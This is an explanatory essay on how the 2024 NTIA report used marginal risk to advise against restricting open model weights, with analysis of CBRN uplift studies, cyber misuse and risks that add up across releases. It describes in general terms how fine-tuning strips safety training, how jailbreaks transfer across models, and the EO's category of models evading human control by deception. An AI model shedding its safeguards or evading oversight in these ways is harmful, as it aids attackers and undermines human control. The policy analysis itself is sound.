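# How the 2024 NTIA report used marginal risk to decide against restricting open model weights

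## Why the Commerce Department was asked about open model weights

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US Commerce Department agency that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, published a report on powerful AI models that anyone can download. President Joe Biden had ordered the report nine months earlier. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA had to advise him whether the government should stop developers from publishing such models. It based its answer on marginal risk, the danger that publishing a model adds to the danger already present from other AI models and other technologies.

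### What publishing the weights changes

A model turns an input, such as a user's question, into an output. The weights are the numbers inside the model that determine the output. Training sets these numbers as the developer runs the model over a vast number of examples. Inside Global Tech's *NTIA Launches Public Engagement Effort Related to AI Executive Order* (2023) reprinted NTIA's explanation for laypeople that weights tell the model "which factors matter a great deal and which matter less or not at all".

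Many developers keep their models' weights private. Customers of these closed models send inputs and get outputs back through a web page or a programming interface (an API), without access to the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. By 2024, Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and several non-profit groups had released some, though not always their best ones. Developers can also choose something in between, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers, or releasing a model in stages and watching for trouble at each stage. Biden's question was about models whose weights are available to anyone.

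NTIA named three consequences of making model weights widely available, the first being that users can change the model. They can fine-tune it by training it further on their own data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. They can also shrink it by storing its numbers less precisely (quantization) or deleting some of them (pruning), and they can merge several models into one. All of this costs far less than building a model from scratch. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) puts the training of Meta's Llama 2 series at 3.3 million hours of processor time, or about $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices, an expense that people who download the models avoid.

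Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user with the weights can train it to stop refusing and post the altered copy for everyone else. Closed models have a version of this problem, since people find prompts that trick them into answering ("jailbreaks") and some developers sell fine-tuning through their API. But the developer of a closed model can screen what customers send and mix safety examples into their fine-tuning data. NTIA judged that neither defence works reliably once the weights are released. Open and closed models therefore differ in how easily their safeguards fail, which is a large part of why the agency thought it had to compare them.

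A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses control over the model and can't see what people do with it. It can't cut off an abusive user or moderate requests that it never receives. Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, can delete a file, but people who already have it can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no central party can shut off. Licence terms don't help much against people who ignore them. Kapoor and colleagues pointed to Meta's first LLaMA model, which the company meant for a restricted group in March 2023 but which leaked onto the internet.

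The third consequence is that users can run the model on their own machines or rented ones. A hospital or a bank can therefore use it without sending confidential records to an AI company, but someone writing malware gets the same privacy. That privacy is incomplete. NTIA noted that large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where there is someone to receive a legal demand to take a model down. Kapoor and colleagues added that some cloud companies specialise in hosting particular models, know which ones they are serving, and could monitor use on the developer's behalf.

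NTIA wrote that the release of model weights, like that of any digital data on the internet, "cannot feasibly be reversed". A government that restricts a harmless model can change its mind later, though it will have lost some research and competition in the meantime, but once it allows the release of a dangerous model it can only deal with the results. Taken alone, this is an argument for caution that any case against restrictions has to overcome. Irreversibility also limits what restrictions could achieve, because they would apply to future models and not affect those already in circulation.

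### The President's order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on 30 October 2023. The order stood until 20 January 2025, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Section 4.6 deals with open weights and contains no presumption for or against publishing them. In the official text in the Federal Register (2023), it opens by saying that publication can bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", such as the removal of safeguards.

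Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to consult the public and report to him with recommendations. The Secretary had to work through the head of NTIA and consult the Secretary of State. The public consultation had to cover the risks of people fine-tuning open-weight models or removing their safeguards, the benefits to innovation and research (including AI safety research), and voluntary, regulatory and international ways to manage both.

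The mandate did not extend to every model with public weights. It concerned "dual-use foundation models", which section 3 defines by several conditions that a model must meet together:

- its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, meaning that it learned from raw material without human labels;
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that include its weights;
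- it is useful across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

Such tasks include substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons; powerful hacking through the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws; and evading human control by deception. A model still counts even if it has safeguards against these uses. This provision matters for open weights because users can train the safeguards away, so having them is little reason to exempt a model.

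The size condition is the weakest part of this definition, as NTIA acknowledged. NTIA interpreted "tens of billions" as at least 10 billion parameters, which put many capable open-weight models outside its remit. It conceded that parameter counts may not track performance. Better architectures and training methods let newer models below the threshold match older ones above it, and NTIA thought this trend could speed up. It made one explicit exception, for biological design tools, which are AI systems that help scientists design things such as DNA sequences or novel organisms. These tools were only beginning to pass 10 billion parameters, and NTIA wanted its discussion to include sufficiently capable ones of any size.

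The condition about dangerous tasks excluded fewer models than one might expect. NTIA called Mixtral 8x7B a dual-use foundation model without showing that it was good at any of the three tasks. In the report, the term is more or less a name for large general-purpose models, not a finding that a given model is dangerous.

The order's reporting threshold is separate from the size condition and is based on training computation. Until the Commerce Department set a new rule, developers had to report to the government any model, open or closed, that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences).

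### How NTIA put the report together

NTIA opened its inquiry on 13 December 2023 at an event held by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington civil-liberties group (NTIA, 2023). Listening sessions followed, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, described a two-hour session with non-profit organisations in *NTIA engages civil society on questions of open foundation models for AI*.

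NTIA (2024) consulted the public mainly through a formal request for comment, which it announced on 21 February. The notice, Federal Register's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), contained nine numbered questions, most with several sub-questions, and gave the public until 27 March to answer. Some of the questions closely anticipate the report. In the second, NTIA asked how the risks of public weights compare with those of non-public weights and of other kinds of software, which is the central comparison in the report. It also asked whether anyone could estimate the time between the appearance of a closed model and that of an open-weight model with similar performance, a measure that later became part of its recommendations. It asked whether any method exists for regaining control of weights already in circulation and what that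 would cost, and whether 10²⁶ operations would remain a useful threshold in the long run.

On 21 March 2024, while the comment period was still open, NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, gave remarks titled *National Security and Open Weight Models* at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a security think tank. NTIA counted 332 comments and two public events, and it wrote that it based its findings largely on what it heard. The report is therefore mostly a survey of other people's arguments and studies, and it has the same gaps.

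The deadline left about four months for writing. The report went to the White House in the last full week of July, according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), and NTIA published it on 30 July.

### Where the marginal-risk idea came from

NTIA adopted a standard that others had already proposed. An endnote in the web edition of the report's background chapter, NTIA's *AI Model Weights*, quotes more than a dozen commenters, including companies and civil-society groups, who urged the agency to judge open weights by their marginal risk. The endnote closes by citing the paper in which Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors worked out the idea. That paper is dated 27 February 2024, the day after the request for comment appeared in print.

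The paper has 25 authors, many of them academics at Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere. Others worked at organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and GitHub. They all wrote on their own behalf, not their employers'. They started from five properties that distinguish open-weight models: broader access, easier customisation, local use, no way to withdraw the model, and poor monitoring. NTIA's three consequences largely overlap with these properties. The paper derives benefits from them, such as competition and scientific research, and then turns to misuse.

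The authors thought that the argument over misuse had gone badly because people were answering different questions. Some researchers, for example, had shown that an open-weight language model could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Others replied that the information was on the internet anyway. Both statements can be true, and neither tells a policymaker how much more likely an attack has become. Kapoor and colleagues therefore defined marginal risk as the extent to which open-weight models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. They borrowed a procedure from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. It has six steps:

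1. Name the misuse, the way somebody would carry it out, and the likely culprits with their resources, since a lone hacker and a state work differently.
2. Establish how much of this misuse already goes on without open-weight models.
3. Set out the defences that already exist, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Show what open-weight models add to that picture, either against the world as it stands or against another stated baseline, such as offering the same model through an API.
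5. Estimate how easily people could strengthen old defences or build new ones, some of them perhaps with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how fast models will improve or how cheap they will become to run.

The paper then checked seven published studies of misuse against this list, one each on spear-phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to their target), hacking, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material. Six of the seven left at least one step incomplete. The paper said that an incomplete study may still be sound, but that it cannot by itself show that open weights raise the risk to society.

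They also worked through two cases themselves, with opposite results. For software that finds security flaws automatically, they judged the marginal risk low. Attackers have long had free tools for the job, defenders can use the same models, and there was no evidence they knew of that anyone had successfully used an open-weight model for it. They did find added risk from altered sexual images of real people. Users had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular individuals, the models ran on ordinary laptops, and there were already real victims.

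The framework has limits, some of which its authors acknowledged. It offers no way to weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit or to account for the downsides of keeping a model closed, so they said it was not a complete basis for deciding on a release. It covers only known dangers. It also leaves out scenarios in which AI systems escape human control. The authors called these speculative and set them aside in a footnote, although evasion of human control is one of the three dangers in Biden's definition.

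NTIA adopted the core of the idea and broadened it. It defined marginal risks and benefits together, as whatever open weights add compared with closed models or other technologies, and it included risks beyond deliberate misuse. It then divided the definition into three conditions, one of which concerns the models already released.

NTIA concluded that the evidence on marginal risk was insufficient to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It therefore advised against immediate restrictions (NTIA 2024) and recommended that the government monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting future models if the evidence changed.

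## What the report counts as a marginal risk

NTIA considered only those benefits and harms that government measures could plausibly change. Among them, it treated a risk or a benefit as marginal if it met three conditions:

1. Its magnitude differs between dual-use foundation models with widely available weights and dual-use foundation models without them. A risk that comes equally from open and closed models doesn't count.
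2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for technologies other than AI and for AI models outside the dual-use definition. A risk that comes equally from an internet search engine, or from a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters, doesn't count.
3. It comes from models that will have widely available weights in the future, "over and above" those whose weights developers have already released.

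NTIA called the comparison with released models most relevant to policies that restrict the publication of weights, since no such policy can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Officials considering a restriction should ask whether future open models will bring "substantially greater" risks or benefits than existing ones. This question matters less for other measures, such as email filters, which stop a fraudulent message whether the sender wrote it with a new model or an older one.

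The conditions apply to benefits as well. If an older open model can already do everything a new one does for a hospital, the new model's marginal benefit to that hospital is zero.

The report's wording varies. The executive summary describes marginal risks as those "unique" to releasing the weights, which is a stricter test than the list. Few dangers are unique to open models, because a determined person can often get a closed model to misbehave too. Many dangers could still be greater with open models, and those count under the list.

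### Which world to compare with

Kapoor and colleagues, whose paper gave NTIA the idea of marginal risk, measured it against closed models and older technologies. Two steps of their procedure, on existing risks and existing defences, include the qualifier "absent open foundation models", so their baseline contains no open-weight models. By contrast, the baseline for NTIA's third condition includes every open-weight model released so far.

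The difference is smaller than it looks, because Kapoor and colleagues also let analysts choose other baselines, including hypothetical ones. They accounted for older models in one case study by assuming that people would keep misusing models already in circulation, however good the safeguards on future ones. They treated this as an assumption behind the result, not as part of the definition.

The public comments that NTIA quoted vary in a similar way. Meta wanted comparisons with existing technologies and closed models. GitHub also wanted comparisons with the dangerous information in books. The Center for Democracy & Technology asked the agency to consider smaller models too, arguing that they carry similar risks and that controlling their spread "would be much harder if not impossible". This argument is close to the second half of the second condition.

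Later surveys also used marginal risk but described the baseline differently. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, found "high-level consensus" on judging openness by marginal risk, relative to existing alternatives such as closed models or other technologies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described marginal risk as the risk a release adds to that from "existing models or other technologies". This wording is closer to NTIA's because existing models include open ones.

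A model's marginal risk can depend heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose that a novice attempting some harmful task succeeds 2% of the time with web search, 5% with the best closed model and 6% with the best open model already released. A new open model that raised the figure to 7% would add 5 percentage points over web search, 2 over the closed model and 1 over existing open models.

All three figures are correct, but each uses a different baseline. The 5 points are the novice's gain from the new model over having no AI. The 2 points are the difference between the new open model and what a closed model's customer can do. The 1 point is what the government would prevent by stopping this release, because a novice who can't get the new model will use the old one. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it meets all of the agency's conditions, so the smallest difference is the one that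 matters for a decision about restricting weights. Under Kapoor and colleagues' definition, the same release would add 2 or 5 points.

How much an increase of 1 percentage point matters depends on the harm. It means ten more successes in a thousand attempts, which would be a nuisance for scams but catastrophic for pathogen releases. The conditions don't specify how large the difference has to be, apart from the advice to look for "substantially greater" risks when considering restrictions.

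### When safeguards fail in both kinds of model

The comparison between open and closed models is hardest to apply to safeguards, because they fail in both. NTIA cited researchers who had used fine-tuning to remove the safety training from GPT-4, a closed model. Defeating a safeguard is therefore a marginal risk of open weights only if it is easier than with a closed model, or if the result spreads further or lasts longer.

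Open and closed models differ most clearly in how long a bypass lasts. Bengio and colleagues noted that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to all its users, but the developer of an open model can't make people install an update.

So the risk probably passes the test, but its size is uncertain. NTIA wrote that the difference between jailbreaking future closed models for weapons information and modifying open ones remained unclear. A fair measurement has to treat the two kinds of model differently. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a set of guidelines from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI. It recommends judging an open model by the most that a well-resourced group could extract from its weights through fine-tuning, and a closed model as its provider runs it, with monitoring and refusals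 in place.

The marginal risk of an open model depends on how well companies protect closed ones. Publishing weights adds little risk if closed models are easy to jailbreak. When developers improve the safeguards on closed models, the marginal risk of every open model rises, even though the open models haven't changed. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues warned analysts not to assume that closed releases are safer and to examine how good their defences are.

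Releasing an open model can also increase the risk from the closed models it is compared with. NTIA observed that attackers can experiment on an open model to find ways to attack closed models that share its properties, and Bengio and colleagues repeated the point in 2026. Suppose, in the invented example, that publishing the new model teaches people a trick that raises the closed model's figure from 5% to 6%. The gap between the open and closed models then shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1, even though the release has increased the risk. Analysts should instead compare the open model with the closed model as it would have been without the release, which nobody can observe directly.

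### The size limit

The comparison with smaller models is more problematic, and the evidence for this comes from NTIA itself. Meta released Llama 3 8B in April 2024, after Biden had signed the order. With 8 billion parameters, it is too small to be a dual-use foundation model, but it beats Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters and meets the size condition, on several benchmarks. NTIA's only source for this was a post on a blogging site for programmers, but the result fits the agency's admission that parameter counts may not track performance.

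NTIA presented this as a reason for better definitions, but it also affects the marginal-risk test. The test's second condition covers only risks that are greater for dual-use foundation models than for other models, so no risk from Llama 3 8B, which is not a dual-use foundation model, can be marginal. Llama 3 8B also becomes part of the baseline for larger models, so Llama 2 70B adds nothing beyond that baseline on the tasks where Llama 3 8B outperforms it.

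Suppose, still using invented numbers, that somebody publishes an open model with 9 billion parameters that gives the novice a 7% chance of success. The new large model also gives a 7% chance, so it adds nothing over the smaller model and no longer poses a marginal risk. The smaller model's own risk doesn't count either, because the model is too small to fall under the definition. The novice's chances have risen from 6% to 7%, but none of that increase counts as marginal risk.

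The condition makes sense as an objection to a law that restricts only large models. If small models can do the same harm and nobody can control them, such a law imposes burdens and prevents little harm. But this is a poor reason to leave the harm out of the assessment, because a small open model has all the properties that led the agency to compare open and closed models, and it is cheaper to run.

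NTIA also recognised that technical progress could justify either a narrower or a broader definition. Once training becomes cheap, a rule that covers every capable model may be impossible to enforce, which favours a narrower definition. But if models of a given size keep getting more capable, a size threshold that was safe one year will miss dangerous models the next, which favours a broader definition. NTIA left the choice to future policymakers. It also did not always keep to its own limit of 10 billion parameters, since it discussed sexual abuse imagery as a risk of open weights although people make it with far smaller models.

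Evo, a biological design tool from the research organisation Arc Institute, shows the same difficulty in a field where the stakes may be higher. It works with DNA, RNA and proteins, and NTIA wrote that it "seems to fit most of the requirements" for a dual-use foundation model. But NTIA noted in an endnote that Evo has about 7 billion parameters, fewer than the order requires. Some other biological tools have only hundreds of millions.

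Evo does well on one half of the second condition. A search engine is a poor substitute for it because, as NTIA explained, design tools may create new information, while language models mostly pass on what is already available. But Evo fails the other half because it is small. NTIA included Evo in the discussion by making an exception for capable biological tools of any size, but it did not amend the condition. Read literally, the list makes Evo part of the baseline for judging larger models, so a bigger biological tool with the same abilities would add no marginal risk.

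### A new model that only matches an old one

When a new model is no more capable than one already in circulation, the comparison with released models clearly implies that withholding it would prevent nothing, because people can download the old one. This is reasonable on its face, and Tse and colleagues agreed that a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

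Much depends on what "matches" means, since two models with the same test scores may differ in how much hardware they need or how easily users can retrain them. Tse and colleagues thought that comparing models at release doesn't settle how much harm may follow. Their example was DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. If a model remains open to jailbreaks, better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and later fine-tuning can weaken its protections further. They advised developers to test again after any material change in training data, architecture, tool use or form of release.

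The answer also depends on the old model staying as easy to get as it was. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that hosting sites can remove a model, which stops few determined people but is a significant barrier for many casual ones. Removal is less useful if an equally capable second model is available. The second model's marginal risk is therefore close to zero at release but may be larger once a site removes the first.

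### How small steps add up

A bigger problem arises when each new model is slightly more dangerous than the last. Bengio and colleagues warned that these small increases can add up to a substantial increase in total risk, even if the marginal risk of each release looks acceptable.

The invented example can continue for five releases, each raising the novice's chance of success by one percentage point, while the chance with the closed model stays at 5%.

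| Release | Chance of success | Added over the previous open model | Added over open models at the start (6%) | Added over the closed model (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7% | 1 point | 1 point | 2 points |
| Second | 8% | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
| Third | 9% | 1 point | 3 points | 4 points |
| Fourth | 10% | 1 point | 4 points | 5 points |
| Fifth | 11% | 1 point | 5 points | 6 points |

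Suppose the government steps in when a release adds 3 points. If it measures from the previous open model, it never steps in, although the novice's chances have nearly doubled. If it measures from the open models at the start, it steps in on the third release. If it measures from the closed model, it steps in on the second.

Even the comparison with closed models may miss the rise, because closed models improve too. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. If the closed model in the example also gained a point before each release after the first, the difference would stay at 2 points. Any baseline that moves with the models has this weakness.

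The moving baseline gives the correct answer for each release taken separately. When the fifth model is ready and the fourth is already public, stopping the fifth prevents an increase of only one percentage point, and the same reasoning was correct at each earlier release. But the government made those earlier decisions too, and a policy adopted before the first release would have governed all of them. The relevant difference for such a policy is between 11% and the level at which it would have stopped the releases.

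That difference shrinks if the government doesn't control the sequence. NTIA warned that if other countries able to develop such models don't restrict them, the risks will persist whatever the United States does. Bengio and colleagues reported that by 2026, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China had become important suppliers of open-weight models. If a foreign company is going to publish the 11% model anyway, an American rule that halts American releases achieves at most a delay.

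The table also treats defences as fixed, though they may improve over the same period. Tse and colleagues proposed that a model crosses a risk threshold when the dangers of its release exceed what society can absorb, so the same model could be acceptable in one year and not in another. Benefits can add up as risks do, and a fair account would include both. Bengio and colleagues identified a flaw in judging releases one at a time, but they didn't estimate how much risk any actual release has added, and how much harm the flaw has allowed so far is unknown.

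### An unsafe model among equally unsafe ones

NTIA recognized that a purely comparative test could go wrong. After explaining why marginal risk is useful, it cautioned that publishing an unsafe open model isn't wise just because equally unsafe systems exist. It added that the risks of both open and closed models should be managed.

The three conditions don't put that statement into effect, because each one compares models or technologies, whereas "unsafe" is a judgement about one model. If the new model is exactly as dangerous as a closed model, or as an open model that people can already download, the comparison removes its risk from the analysis. NTIA based its recommendations about open models on the remaining risks, so it had no way to count the case that its warning describes.

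A more generous reading starts from the agency's task, which was to assess policies aimed specifically at open models, as opposed to "interventions to address risks more broadly". A danger common to open and closed models would then call for rules that apply to both, and the warning would serve as a reminder to everyone else that the danger remains. This reading works fairly well for the comparison with closed models, since a requirement to test all powerful models before release, for instance, wouldn't single out open ones.

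It works less well when the equally unsafe system is another open model. The warning is then about whether to publish the new model, the decision for which NTIA thought comparison with released models was most relevant. The agency's test for intervention doesn't help either. NTIA wanted the government to consider acting once risks had crossed set thresholds "such that the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefit". A model that only matches its predecessor has roughly zero marginal risk and marginal benefit, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.

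Tse and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the baseline comparison and adding "red lines", outcomes they regard as unacceptable in fields such as biological weapons and cyber attacks. They said a developer should suspend or postpone the release of a model that crosses a red line until it has evaluated the model again. Stated that way, the rule would hold back a dangerous model even if an equally dangerous one were already public. They also advised developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in capabilities had changed the right threshold for release.

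An absolute limit of this kind, or a baseline fixed at some date, would catch the five small steps in the table. But it would eventually block a model that adds almost nothing to what people can already download. The public would then lose that model's benefits in exchange for very little protection, an outcome the agency wanted to avoid.

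## Weapons, cyber attacks, foreign military use and disinformation

NTIA applied the marginal-risk test to specific dangers. It firmly concluded that open weights had worsened one of them, the production of sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. It was much less sure about weapons, cyber attacks, foreign military use, deepfakes of politicians and disinformation. The agency ran no experiments, so its conclusions depend on the studies, news reports and public comments it had by mid-2024, and several of these are about closed models.

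| Risk | What NTIA compared open models with | Verdict in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Closed models and Internet sources such as search engines | Added risk "unclear", although no current model offers uplift over the Internet |
| Offensive cyber operations | Closed models, free attack tools and attackers' existing methods | "Unclear", and probably largest for phishing |
| Military and intelligence use by "countries of concern" | Those countries' own research and closed models | "Unknown" |
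| Political deepfakes | Closed image, video and voice generators | Some added risk, but perhaps not a substantial amount |
| Disinformation | Closed models and disinformation made without AI | Assessments "mixed" |

### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Open weights might help non-experts who want a CBRN weapon, because people who can neither build an advanced model nor get past a closed model's refusals can obtain the weights or modified copies of them. They could use a language model to gather scattered technical information or as a laboratory assistant, and could train it further on specialist data.

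NTIA's *Public Safety*, the web edition of the chapter on weapons and cyber attacks, cites some evidence that such modification is cheap. Researchers removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200 without spoiling the model's performance. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the agency that less than a month after the release of Evo, the open model for DNA, somebody had trained it further on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The center concluded that a developer's decision to leave dangerous abilities out of an open model is "far from final". These viruses aren't known to cause disease, so the example is evidence of how quickly people adapt an open model but provides little evidence of how much harm they could do with it.

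NTIA also gave reasons why a model's advice might matter less than it seems. Design information may not be the highest barrier, because producing the pathogen, toxin or chemical also takes expertise and equipment. The risk also depends on how easily people can get materials, whether they want to use such weapons, and how well existing legal bans work. Developers might be able to weaken a model's dangerous knowledge before releasing the model, but the agency thought researchers understood too little about how well such safeguards work compared with those on closed models.

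### RAND's experiment with attack planning

NTIA cited one experiment in five endnotes on weapons and on the difficulty of monitoring modified models. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the experiment, a red-team study (an exercise in which researchers play the attackers) run at RAND, an American policy research organisation.

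Twelve teams of three people each had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan for a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. Four teams could use only the Internet. The other eight could also use one of two unnamed language models from summer 2023, labeled LLM A and LLM B. The researchers assigned the teams at random, tried to give each one members who knew biology, strategy and language models, and barred everyone from using the dark web and printed sources.

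Eight experts, four on biology and four on operations, then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They met for two days to debate their scores and then scored the plans again. Mouton and colleagues combined the biology and operations scores into a "viability" score by taking the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. This gives plans with uneven scores a lower result than an ordinary average would. One team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its viability was 2.37 instead of 2.88.

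| Teams | Average viability | Difference from Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only (4 teams) | 3.52 | – | – |
| With LLM A (4 teams) | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| With LLM B (4 teams) | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| With either model (8 teams) | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05 before claiming an effect, and none of these p-values came close. No plan scored 7 or higher, the threshold for "satisfactory". Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not help with planning a biological attack.

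Twelve teams is a very small sample, however. A rough calculation from the published averages and t-value gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. The study could therefore have missed a real improvement of more than half a point, though even that would have left the average plan well short of satisfactory. Scores among the Internet-only teams ranged from 2.99 to 4.32, and the researchers thought that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model. They wanted to repeat the exercise with more people and more models.

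The study is weakest on non-experts, the people NTIA was most worried about. Mouton and colleagues added two teams with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. Both had a 2023 model, and they scored only 2.12 and 1.25, against 3.57 for the Internet-only team in the same scenario. But no similar team worked without a model, so the study can't show whether these novices would have done even worse without one.

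Another team was made up of people skilled at jailbreaking. Its plan scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams, but only four experts judged it, without the joint discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. After reading the team's chat logs, the researchers attributed the score to its diligent reading of academic papers, not to the model.

The study's implications for open weights depend on why the models didn't help. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the Internet. Those refusals are an effective safeguard in a closed model, but users can train them out of an open one, so LLM A's poor results don't show what it could do without them. LLM B is more informative because one team using it said they could easily get around its safeguards. The LLM B teams still scored lower than those with only the Internet, possibly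 because they trusted wrong answers or lost time checking them.

In NTIA's terms, the study compares a model with another technology, the Internet, and not an open model with a closed one. It doesn't identify LLM A or LLM B as open or closed.

Mouton and colleagues also noted that of the 209,706 attacks the Global Terrorism Database records over 50 years, 36 used a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero. They took this as a sign that such attacks are difficult in themselves. But they also mentioned the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose attempt with botulinum toxin failed because its members didn't understand the bacterium. If ignorance stopped them, a better adviser could make a difference, and the historical record is less reassuring than it first appears.

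Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the study and its press release had concluded that language models don't increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The researchers found no significant difference for two models at the planning stage, and they warned in their key findings that they hadn't measured how far those models were from the knowledge an attacker needs.

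### The claim that no model offered uplift

NTIA called the comparison between open models, closed models and search engines "unclear", then wrote, "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks". Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than with the other means they have, in this case open sources on the Internet.

This is a much stronger claim than "unclear", because it covers every model in existence and four very different kinds of weapon. The sentence's only endnote, number 49, cites no test of any model. It gives a counterexample, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and cites a company article about making AlphaFold widely available.

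NTIA didn't explain how AlphaFold might help anyone make a weapon, and perhaps it wouldn't. The endnote doesn't make clear whether the agency meant to add a small qualification or exempt biological design tools altogether. The second reading fits better with the agency's view that design tools, unlike language models, may create information that no search engine could supply.

RAND's study was the obvious one to cite for the sentence, but NTIA cited it in the surrounding passages instead. The study would have supported only the narrower claim that two language models from 2023 gave no detectable help with planning a biological attack. It did not cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, or laboratory work. In the next paragraph, NTIA conceded that earlier evaluations might not cover all the available open models, or closed models whose weights someone could later publish. It also asked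 future researchers to treat the four kinds of weapon separately.

The difference between the two statements matters because NTIA's test doesn't count a risk as marginal if a search engine poses it equally. If no model offered uplift over the Internet, every released open model had zero marginal risk in this field, whereas if the comparison was unclear, that risk was unknown. The agency's general conclusion, that the evidence was insufficient either way, follows more naturally from "unclear". NTIA did at least limit the stronger claim to current models, and it warned that later ones might pose risks if they reasoned better over several steps or if developers trained them on confidential or carefully selected CBRN data.

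RAND later published a paper with nearly the opposite message. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that safety assessments had been falsely reassuring because of poor benchmarks and too much faith in tacit knowledge as a barrier. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that is hard to put into writing, and the need for it is a main reason to think that instructions alone won't produce a weapon. Brent and McKelvey's case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive.

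The case is good evidence that a lone amateur can learn difficult laboratory work. It is weaker evidence about AI, since he managed without a language model, and chemistry may be a poor guide to growing viruses. But it undermines the assumption that the laboratory stage will stop people whatever advice they have. NTIA had treated that obstacle as a possible limit on the risk, citing the earlier RAND study.

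In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with language models from mid-2025 and some with only the Internet. About 5% of those with models completed the core sequence, against about 7% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but those differences weren't statistically significant either. The trial supports NTIA's doubts about the importance of information better than anything the agency had in 2024. But it tested only novices and mid-2025 models, and it didn't compare open models with closed ones.

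Developers have become less willing to rule out the danger. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training obtain CBRN weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution for biology with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, while saying that it had no definitive evidence of such help for novices. Both companies were acting on uncertainty, not measured uplift. Both models are closed, but the companies' statements are indirectly relevant to open weights because open models have tended to catch up with closed ones within a year or so. A company that can't rule out uplift in its own closed model has little basis for applying NTIA's sentence to models after 2024.

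### Cyber attacks

In cyber security, too, the possible added risk comes from how easily attackers can modify a model that somebody else has trained. NTIA thought this might be more practical for them than getting around a closed model's safeguards. It expected groups that attack regularly to gain the most, because they have data and test environments for training. The possible uses it listed were fraudulent messages and cloned voices, automated discovery of software flaws, writing malware, and attacks on other AI models. An endnote mentions a jailbreak that researchers discovered on Llama 2 and that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude. The agency also worried that a larger number of attacks might overwhelm the police, even if no single attack became more sophisticated.

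The evidence of actual misuse was thin. A news report that relied on the security company CrowdStrike connected Llama 2 with the theft of employees' login details. NTIA wrote in the main text that the model "may have helped" the attackers, but in an endnote that it "has already helped" them. NTIA did not compare Llama 2 in either place with the tools the attackers would otherwise have used, as marginal risk requires.

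The evidence of capability was stronger, but it came from closed models. NTIA quoted Fang and colleagues, who found in February 2024 that some language-model agents could break into websites without human feedback. The agency's endnote specifies that these models had closed weights. This result makes the question of open weights more urgent, because an open model with the same ability would have no provider to monitor it, but it doesn't measure how much risk open models added in 2024.

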